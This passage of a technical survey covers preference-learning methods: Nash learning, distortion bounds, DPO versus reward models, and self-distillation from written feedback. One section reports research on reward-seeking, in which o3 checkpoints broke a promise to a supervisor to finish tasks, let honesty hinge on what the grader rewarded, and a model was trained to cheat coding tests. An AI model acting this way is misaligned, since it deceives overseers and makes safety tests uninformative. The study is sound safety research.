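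In the lease example, this reward changes during training. If the policy starts by writing the three replies equally often, B beats a random reply from the policy 63% of the time and A 57%, counting a tie as half a win. At first, B becomes more common and C rarer. Once C makes up less than a fifth of the replies, A gets a higher reward than B and eventually replaces it. With a reward fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons, the policy would have stopped at B. Swamy and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward modelling, or DPO, might also reach the equilibrium on average if the developer kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs. Whether the policy ends up at A or B therefore depends more on which replies people compare than on whether there is a reward model.

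A KL penalty can reverse the outcome again. In the game of Munos and colleagues, if the reference probabilities are equal, a penalty weight above about 0.43 keeps C's probability above one fifth, so B stays ahead of A.

#### Experiments

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. Their best method trained the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. Its summaries beat those of a model trained on a learned reward 60% of the time, while summaries from plain self-play beat them 49% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94% of the time but lost to the reward-trained model 85% of the time, so learning to beat one fixed opponent was a poor substitute for finding the equilibrium. They say these results don't show that either approach is better, partly because the preference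 model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

Swamy and colleagues used simulated preferences to compare self-play with a method that uses a reward model. When they pooled three groups whose combined preferences formed a cycle, self-play came close to the exact equilibrium, while the reward-model method usually settled on a single option. Self-play also matched or beat the reward model on control tasks where one true reward explained every comparison, even though such tasks should favour a reward model. When they flipped some of the answers at random, self-play kept up with the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model can smooth out such errors because it averages over many comparisons.

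These methods don't clearly save effort. Self-play needs new comparisons throughout training, and a developer who trains a preference model to supply them, as Munos and colleagues did, still has to train a separate network. The preference model must also process at least two replies to score one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that simple self-play may be unstable and proposes a modified version for language models.

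### How much benefit the average user can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly these methods can serve a population with mixed preferences. Each user values each reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A method's *distortion* is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the method's policy, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the average value they could have had.

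If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies, even with unlimited users. As in reward-rational choice, β measures how reliably people pick what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.53.

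This happens because a strong preference still counts as only one choice. Suppose 11.2% of users value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, and everyone else values that reply at 0 and all others at 0.05. At β = 5, the minority picks its favourite almost every time, and the majority picks against it only slightly more often than not, so every pooled comparison splits about evenly. The pooled comparisons therefore don't distinguish the minority's favourite from the other replies, even though its average value is 0.112, about 2.5 times that of any other.

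Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, with or without a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy. Reward modelling does worse. With no KL limit, its distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice the optimum. Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound equal to the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 at β = 5. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this upper bound to twice the formula, or 5.1 at the same β, and proved the same upper bound for the Copeland rule. DPO has the same distortion as reward modelling because both produce the same policy in this idealised setting.

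With a KL limit, the distortion of reward modelling and DPO can grow exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve an excellent reply that the reference policy almost never gives. The KL limit prevents the trained policy from learning to give it, which leaves one reply that most users find slightly useful and another that only a tiny minority values. The reward for each depends mainly on how often it beats the excellent reply. The minority's favourite does so more often, so it gets the higher reward and the policy learns to give it, even though it is worthless to nearly everyone. Nash learning avoids this because it compares its policy only with others inside the KL limit.

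This is the best theoretical argument for optimising preferences without a single reward, but it is about worst cases. The exponential example requires the compared replies to differ greatly from those the reference policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match. The bounds also assume that people choose almost at random when they care little, so the data contain some information about how strong their preferences are. The raters in the lease example always pick the reply they rank higher, so their choices contain no such information. A better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean that A, which Nash learning chooses, is better for those users than B.

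### Why a richer model does not remove the conflict

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why a larger reward model that distinguishes replies more finely may not fit pooled preferences better. A reward model computes its score from its internal representation of a reply, so two replies with the same representation get the same score.

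Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different replies as identical. The *agreement cost* comes from forcing preferences between the replies it still distinguishes onto a single scale. A finer representation reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more conflicts.

In their example, two-thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. A crude representation that can't tell reply 1 from reply 3 wrongly predicts an even split between them. A representation that distinguishes all three still can't fit these majorities with a single reward. Each two-to-one majority requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08, but gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three replies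 the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. The crude representation does equally well, because merging replies 1 and 3 also makes their comparison with reply 2 come out even. The finer representation therefore converts the whole embedding loss into agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues measured both parts on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If a richer representation contains everything in a simpler one, a perfectly fitted model could do at least as well without using the extra detail, so any rise in the total at larger sizes must come from limits on the reward or from imperfect fitting. It is safer to conclude that beyond some point a better representation stops helping, because the remaining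 error comes from disagreement between people.

A representation that is too simple can do more obvious harm. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. In the lease example, such a model might rank C above B, though no rater prefers C to B.

The same tradeoff applies to DPO, because its implicit reward also assigns one number to each reply. Dong and colleagues proved that its loss splits in a similar way and found the same pattern in their experiments. They also studied training the representation and the reward together while the policy shifts towards high-scoring replies. This process isn't guaranteed to reduce either source of error, and it can settle only when the reward gives the same score to every reply the policy still produces.

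### One policy still has to choose

Training the policy directly doesn't avoid these conflicts, because a policy that knows nothing about the user must give everyone the same reply or the same mixture of replies. Mixing is not necessarily fairer. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, an assistant that writes A and B in those proportions gives users their first choice 52% of the time, while one that always writes A does so 60% of the time.

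In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on information about the user, such as saved settings or earlier conversations. If half the users value only one reply and the other half value only another, any policy that is the same for all users achieves an average value of 1/2, while one that depends on the user's group can achieve 1. Ordinary Nash learning guarantees a good result only for the population as a whole. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and extends that guarantee to every group on a list that the developer supplies, even if the groups overlap.

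They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is a small test, and the method depends on the groups being informative. If what the system knows about a user is unrelated to what they want, the best worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

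A reward model could take the same information as an input, and the tenant's wish for brevity would then no longer be hidden context. Developers could also learn more from raters by recording who made each choice. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out which types of people are in the population and how common each type is, but one is not. How faithfully the policy reflects disagreement therefore depends more on what the developer records about people, and on whether the policy can use it, than on whether training includes a reward model.

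## A summarisation experiment on why the reward model helps

A reward model fitted to comparisons contains no information about people's wishes that the comparisons lack, yet training with one often works better than training on the comparisons directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, then uses summarisation experiments to investigate why they differ in practice.

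### Why the reward model should make no difference

The *data processing inequality* is the theorem in information theory that no calculation on a set of data can add information about whatever produced the data. Fitting a reward model is such a calculation, and anyone with the comparisons and the starting network could repeat it and get the same scores. Using the reward model to score the policy's new replies adds no information about what a person thinks of them. If no rater ever compared a reply that cited the lease's clause with one that didn't, the score for citing it is a guess, and scoring more replies won't improve the guess. Fitting can also lose information, because different sets of comparisons can produce the same reward model.

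The inequality limits how much information there is, but not how easily a learner can use it. The clues in a Sudoku already determine the solution, so filling in more squares adds no information, though it does make the puzzle easier.

The equivalence theorem is about the policies themselves. Suppose a developer scores each reply by the log-probability that some policy gives it, and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores best predict the raters' choices. This is DPO without the reference policy. Now suppose the developer instead fits a reward model that can express exactly the same scores. The data and the loss are the same, so the best reward is the same too, $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then maximises

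$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero only when π and $\hat\pi$ are identical, so the second stage returns the policy that the direct method already found. The result also holds for DPO with a reference policy, as long as the policy network can represent the best policies.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and matching sets of functions, but not plentiful data. If several solutions fit the comparisons equally well, the same ones are available to both methods. The theorem doesn't cover the counterexample by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO moves probability to a reply that the reference policy never produces, because a reward model could match this only by giving that reply an infinite reward.

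Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which makes demonstrations more likely and the model's own answers less likely. In a variant with a linear loss, the expected update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because pushing down the model's own answers has no effect on average. Suppose the model writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and one adjustable number sets the odds. Pushing down A lowers that number by 0.2, while pushing down B raises it by 0.8. A comes up four times as often, so the average change is −0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The cancellation isn't exact in the usual version of SPIN, because its logistic loss gives some pairs of demonstrations and model answers more weight than others.

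### The experiment

The experiment used Pythia language models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model, fine-tuned on example summaries, and learned from the same set of about 93,000 comparisons. The direct method was ordinary DPO. For the two-stage method, the team made a reward model by adding one layer that outputs a score to a copy of the fine-tuned model. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair.

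Many earlier studies compared DPO with PPO, so the optimiser differed as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues trained the policy with DPO's loss and the same settings in both cases, and changed only the pairs. They call the two-stage version *online DPO*, which amounts to one round of the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when both methods were trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO, without any new human judgements. The team matched the number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain this. Online DPO also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise, so GPT-4o's judging preferences don't explain it either.

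One explanation Swamy and colleagues considered is that DPO may fail to keep the policy close to the reference on replies outside its dataset. They accept that this contributes, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap in earlier studies, and both methods here used the same regulariser.

The new pairs might instead make the search easier without adding information, like extra filled-in squares in the Sudoku. If so, adding more pairs should help further. The team nearly tripled the number of new pairs by adding posts from the fine-tuning set, but the win rate barely changed.

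Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the team replaced the original comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models, with pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved a policy that had already been trained with ordinary DPO on this narrower dataset.

Another explanation is that a policy learns more from its own current output than from other models' summaries. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels add no information, and that one could in theory calculate the best policy from the reward without sampling anything. This objection is weak because the question is what helps a real learner. One of their own results also counts against it. On their narrow dataset, where the fine-tuned model had written the pairs, ordinary DPO did about as well as online DPO from the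 same starting point. We would expect this if much of the original gap came from training on the policy's own summaries, although GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the results.

The last of these explanations is that reward models generalise better than policies. The team compared an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward trained without a reference policy. The explicit model predicted unseen comparisons best and DPO's implicit reward predicted them worst. The same order held when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. So reward models do generalise better, but that still needs explaining, because all three learned from the same comparisons and started from the same model.

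### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the *generation-verification gap* as an explanation, meaning that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Ng and Russell defended rewards on similar grounds, but they had in mind rewards with far fewer parameters than policies. A language model's reward model is often as large as its policy. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the fact that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, whatever the network's size.

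If a simple reward explains the raters' choices, the reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. The second stage then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are not best for any simple reward. The team proved that DPO would give the same result as the two-stage method if a developer could restrict its search to the smaller set. The only known way to do that is to fit a simple reward and then optimise it.

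A small example shows why the policy has more to learn. Suppose a reply about the lease earns 1 if it ends by citing the clause and 0 otherwise, and the opening word makes no difference. After "Yes", the reference policy goes on to cite the clause 80% of the time, and after "Sure" only 10% of the time. A reward model has to learn only that citing the clause is good. The policy must choose its opening word before the ending exists, so it needs the value of each opening:

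$$q(\text{opening})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,\big|\,\text{opening}\big]$$

With β = 0.5, this is 0.91 for "Yes" and 0.25 for "Sure", so the best policy raises the odds of "Yes" against "Sure" by a factor of 3.7. It does so even though the reward doesn't depend on the opening, and the right preference between openings depends on what the reference policy tends to write. In a long reply, the policy has to get the right preference at every word.

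If the hypothesis is right, online DPO should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan, and online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by about 1% at most. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A perfect judge would have to have memorised every reference summary, and could then write the best answer by copying it. Online DPO gave no improvement in this test, although there was still room to improve, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

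Varying the reward model's size gave results that also support the hypothesis. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Judging these summaries therefore doesn't seem to require much capacity.

These tests are also the best evidence against the idea that training on a model's own output is enough, because online DPO used fresh samples in both and gained almost nothing. But each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. For example, a two-word summary may leave little room for one policy to beat another.

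Part of the explanation, that implicit rewards judge worse because the policy has to learn to write, can't hold in general. In the route-finding puzzle of Razin and colleagues, an implicit reward judged well although its policy never wrote a correct route. They also proved that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148, so correct answers that start out extremely rare can still be rare after training.

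Their own explanation, that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording, fits the summarisation results fairly well. In a simplified setting with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, they proved that an implicit reward never does better than chance on words it hasn't seen in training, while an explicit one can. ROUGE-L scores summaries on exact wording, so a method sensitive to wording should do relatively well on it, as ordinary DPO did. The generation-verification gap may still explain why a simple reward helps the policy, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. They also cover only one task and use models that are small by current standards.

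### When each method should win

The equivalence theorem fails if either network can't represent what it needs to. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens in each case, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. They measured each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
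|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Both methods find the best policy | DPO finds the best policy; the two-stage method may not |
| Policy network can't | Two-stage method finds the best available policy; DPO may not | Either can win |

When only the policy network is too limited, the two-stage method has the true reward and can use the policy's capacity where it raises that reward most. DPO uses the capacity to predict the comparisons, including ones between replies that a good policy would never produce. Training on new comparisons of the policy's own replies doesn't always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO follow the true objective. When only the reward model is too limited, the two-stage method optimises the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't train a separate reward model. If both networks are limited in the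 same way, ordinary DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. The two-stage method beat online DPO when they gave it the true reward and froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when they trained the whole policy but froze most of the reward model. Developers rarely know which of these situations they are in. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, so it might have been weak, but it might also have been large enough, because a reward can be much simpler than the policy that maximises it.

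With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both networks are adequate. In a task with two-token replies, each first token has *d* features, of which only *k* affect its reward. Shi and colleagues proved that after *n* comparisons a reward model's error can be as low as about *k* log *d* / *n*, while DPO's is at least about *d* / *n* once *n* reaches roughly *d*². As with the opening word in the lease example, DPO has to learn how the first token affects what comes next, so features that don't affect the reward still affect what DPO has to learn.

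The fewer features matter, the more this helps. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 200 of 4,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 1,660 and, ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's. If only ten matter, the error is about 48 times smaller.

The proof also lets the reward model reach the lower error by searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are thousands. A faster method has a guarantee of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, but this is worse than DPO's guarantee in the range where the lower limit for DPO applies. An ordinary reward model would benefit only if its training happened to favour simple rewards, as Swamy and colleagues also assume. In the GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit rewards did outperform DPO's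 implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier reached similar conclusions for the case where the reward and, up to a constant, the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Apart from a term due to the KL penalty, the two-stage method falls short of the best policy by about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ and DPO by about $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of features in the reward and the policy. If the developer sets β to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's shortfall becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which is about ten times that of the two-stage method when the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward.

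When no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, the two-stage method has an extra error that more data can't remove. DPO's extra error shrinks as the developer lowers β. The results in both papers therefore favour DPO when the reward model is inadequate. They differ when the reward and the policy have the same number of features. The bounds of Nika and colleagues give neither method a clear advantage in that case, while Shi and colleagues show that using a reward model can still work better if few of the features matter and the policy generates one token at a time.

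### Do human values have few dimensions?

A simple reward helps only if what people want is simple enough to learn. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 essay, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a hopeful sign, because we would expect such compression to produce it.

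The essay's main evidence is a formula from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on learning from demonstrations. To match an expert to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where *k* is the number of features and γ the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features about 120 million. The essay concludes that learning complex values would need at least 20 billion demonstrations and is therefore hopeless, while simpler values might be manageable.

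This misreads the formula, which gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough but not always necessary. Real learners can need far fewer. IQ-Learn came close to the expert on several simulated walking tasks after a single demonstration. The length of the task also matters about as much as the complexity of the values, since changing γ to 0.9 cuts the figure for a thousand features to about 210 million. The formula also assumes the learner already knows which features matter. Finding ten relevant features among thousands is a different problem, closer to the one Shi and colleagues study.

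The essay also cites research on language models' internal representations. In one study, four directions accounting for about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. A commenter replied that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. Another objection was that people's values depend on their experience as well as on inborn rewards, so simple inborn rewards don't imply simple values.

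The essay is right that values with fewer independent parts are easier to learn, but its claim that learning is impossible without a bottleneck has little support. It proposes a useful test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices on value questions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons.

### A cost of training against a score

The second stage may also teach the policy to aim at the score, which is called *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model has beliefs about its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. In over-optimisation, by contrast, a policy can exploit an error in its reward without knowing that a reward exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different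 stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

When developers and the grader agree, a model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards. The researchers therefore taught copies of each version that the two disagree. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the styles swapped. The documents described what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but never how an AI system responded. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader rewards, the model puts the grader first. Other pairings replaced the users or the grader with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

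Later versions sided more with the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that this increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. In each copy, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

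| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main change is the fall to 9%. It usually kept its promise when it thought the grader wanted that, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, its honesty again depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted late in training than early on.

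Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known loyalties. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though it often failed for the copy trained to please users. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another copy to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, that copy's tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model.

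The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than a model's beliefs. The researchers examined several alternative explanations, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend.

The problem can also arise with rewards that aren't learned. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader of the kind developers use for verifiable rewards. A program that checks answers may be harder to fool, but a policy can still learn to predict what the program will accept. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader could produce a model that behaves well only where it expects grading. Further training might not correct this, because a reward-seeking policy that predicts its grader accurately gets as much reward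 as one that does what its developers intended. Such a model would also do well on safety tests, making them less informative.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs never scores the policy's own output, so it may create less of this pressure. None of these experiments tested a model trained only that way, and such a model could still learn to cater to the people who made the comparisons. Online DPO, self-play and GAIL all score what the policy writes or does, so they share the risk whether or not they keep a reward model. Scoring the policy's own output may also explain much of the two-stage method's advantage in the summarisation experiment. But that experiment used one round of 25 summaries per post, which is far less training than o3 received, and the trend across o3's run suggests that the risk grows with more training against a score.

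## Written feedback as context: self-distillation in place of a score

A language model can often fix a bad answer once someone tells it what was wrong. If the prompt contains the assistant's five-paragraph reply about the lease and the tenant's complaint about it, the model's next attempt will probably open with the answer. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The improvement lasts only while the complaint is in the prompt, so the next tenant gets another five-paragraph reply.

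Since 2022, researchers have made such improvements permanent through *self-distillation*, which uses the same model in two roles. The *self-teacher* has extra information in its prompt that the student lacks, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. Early versions used fixed information, such as a list of guidelines. In 2026 several groups used feedback on each answer instead, so they could train on a written complaint without converting it to a score.

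### How SDPO learns from a complaint

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A program, a person or another model returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. It doesn't write a new one.
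4. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards the recomputed ones.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at every position $t$ in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, $f$ is the feedback, and the bar means the self-teacher stays fixed during the update. Otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

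The loss gives every possible next token $v$ its own *advantage*, which here means the credit or blame that training assigns to it:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\bar\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the long reply about the lease began with "Subletting", which the model had given a probability of 0.6, while "Yes" had 0.1. With the complaint in its prompt, the model gives "Subletting" 0.2 and "Yes" 0.4. The advantage of "Subletting" is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, and that of "Yes" is log(0.4/0.1), or +1.39. Training lowers the probability of "Subletting" and raises that of "Yes", although "Yes" never appeared in the reply. Later in the reply, where the model cites the correct clause, the complaint barely changes the probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero.

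Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard score-based method, assigns credit much more coarsely. It samples several answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same value, which is that answer's score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers pass a test, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the other six gets −0.25. In a failing answer, "subletting" and the correct clause number would therefore get the same penalty. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

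SDPO takes little more computation than GRPO, because recomputing probabilities for existing text is much faster than writing new text. It needs some stabilising, because training eventually diverged when the self-teacher was always an exact copy of the latest student. Hübotter and colleagues had more success when the self-teacher followed the student slowly or stayed close to the original model.

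### SDPO against GRPO

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if another of the model's attempts had succeeded. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The team trained and evaluated on the same problems, using half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for evaluation. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly the model learned these problems than of how it would do on new ones.

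They also compared the methods on science questions and tool use, with separate test questions and scores as the only feedback. For each failed attempt, SDPO put a successful attempt at the same question in the self-teacher's prompt. SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. About two-thirds of this gain came from one of the ten combinations of task and model, chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO scored higher in three of the ten.

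SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and assigns credit token by token. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but clearly beat GRPO. So one number per answer can be a useful training signal if it reflects the content of the feedback.

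The self-teacher doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. On the hardest programming problems, its initial success rate was below 1% for almost every question and zero for 78% of them. The team trained a separate copy of the model on each question, using the error messages from its failed attempts. On nine very hard problems, this found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the original model and 35.6% for keeping the past feedback in the prompt. GRPO couldn't have started learning on these problems until an attempt happened to succeed.

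SDPO depends heavily on how well the model uses its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size within the Qwen3 family and was slight for the smallest models. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

These experiments use no learned reward, but they still rely on a program to decide which attempts count as correct solutions. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO works for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. The tenant's complaint is feedback on that kind of task.

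### Demonstrations, and the reward that remains

The extra information can also be a demonstration. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) puts an expert's answer in the self-teacher's prompt and asks it for its own answer, including the reasoning. The student generates its own attempt, and the self-teacher supplies the probabilities at each token. This works like DAgger, but the expert writes one answer in advance instead of correcting each attempt.

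Shenfeld and colleagues show that this procedure still maximises an implicit reward. They start from the same formula as DPO, which expresses a reward through the best policy and the current one. Nobody knows the best policy, so they assume that the model with a demonstration $c$ in its prompt is a good approximation. Up to scale and a constant, the reward is then

$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

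This is the sum of the token advantages over the whole answer. SDPO has the same implicit reward, with feedback in place of the demonstration. Unlike a conventional reward model, this reward differs for each demonstration or complaint, and nobody has to put two people's complaints on one scale. But the student's weights are shared, so a student that can't distinguish two tenants has to learn a compromise between their complaints.

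Shenfeld and colleagues tested their assumption on a task where the model must choose the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% as the self-teacher, with a demonstration in its prompt. The perfect score alone is weak evidence because the demonstration contains the answer, but they also read 50 of the self-teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid. The self-teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, about half the 1.26 that ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations produced. Models that stay close to their starting point tend to forget less.

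### Other ways to train on words

SDPO uses a critique to locate mistakes, whereas the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues learns to write answers that would receive a given critique. After training on a fixed set of answers and critiques, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.8% on five mathematics tests, slightly below the 30.4% from training only on correct answers. Luo and colleagues then prompted the model for answers that would earn praise, collected new critiques from the language model GPT-5-nano, and trained on those. This raised the average to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO trained on scores from GPT-5-nano.

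The model had learned what the critiques meant. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% when asked for an answer that would be called accurate and clear, and 17.1% when asked for one that would be called incoherent and incomplete. Training on bad answers hadn't stopped it from giving good ones. But requests for concise answers destabilised the second stage. Short answers drew praise for being concise, training on that praise made the next answers shorter, and their length eventually collapsed. Luo and colleagues solved this by excluding requests that mentioned length. Leaving them out is reasonable for mathematics, but it would discard the main point of the tenant's complaint.

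Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model rewrite its answer after a critique and then train it to produce the rewritten answer from the original question alone. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but barely changed the first, which matters more because most users want a good answer straight away.

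Their method still uses a score, and credits each rewritten answer with its own score minus the average score of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight are right after the critique. Each rewritten answer then gets a credit of 0.75, whereas it would get none if the rewritten answers were compared only with each other. A second method trains the model to predict the critique as well as answer the question. Both methods beat GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

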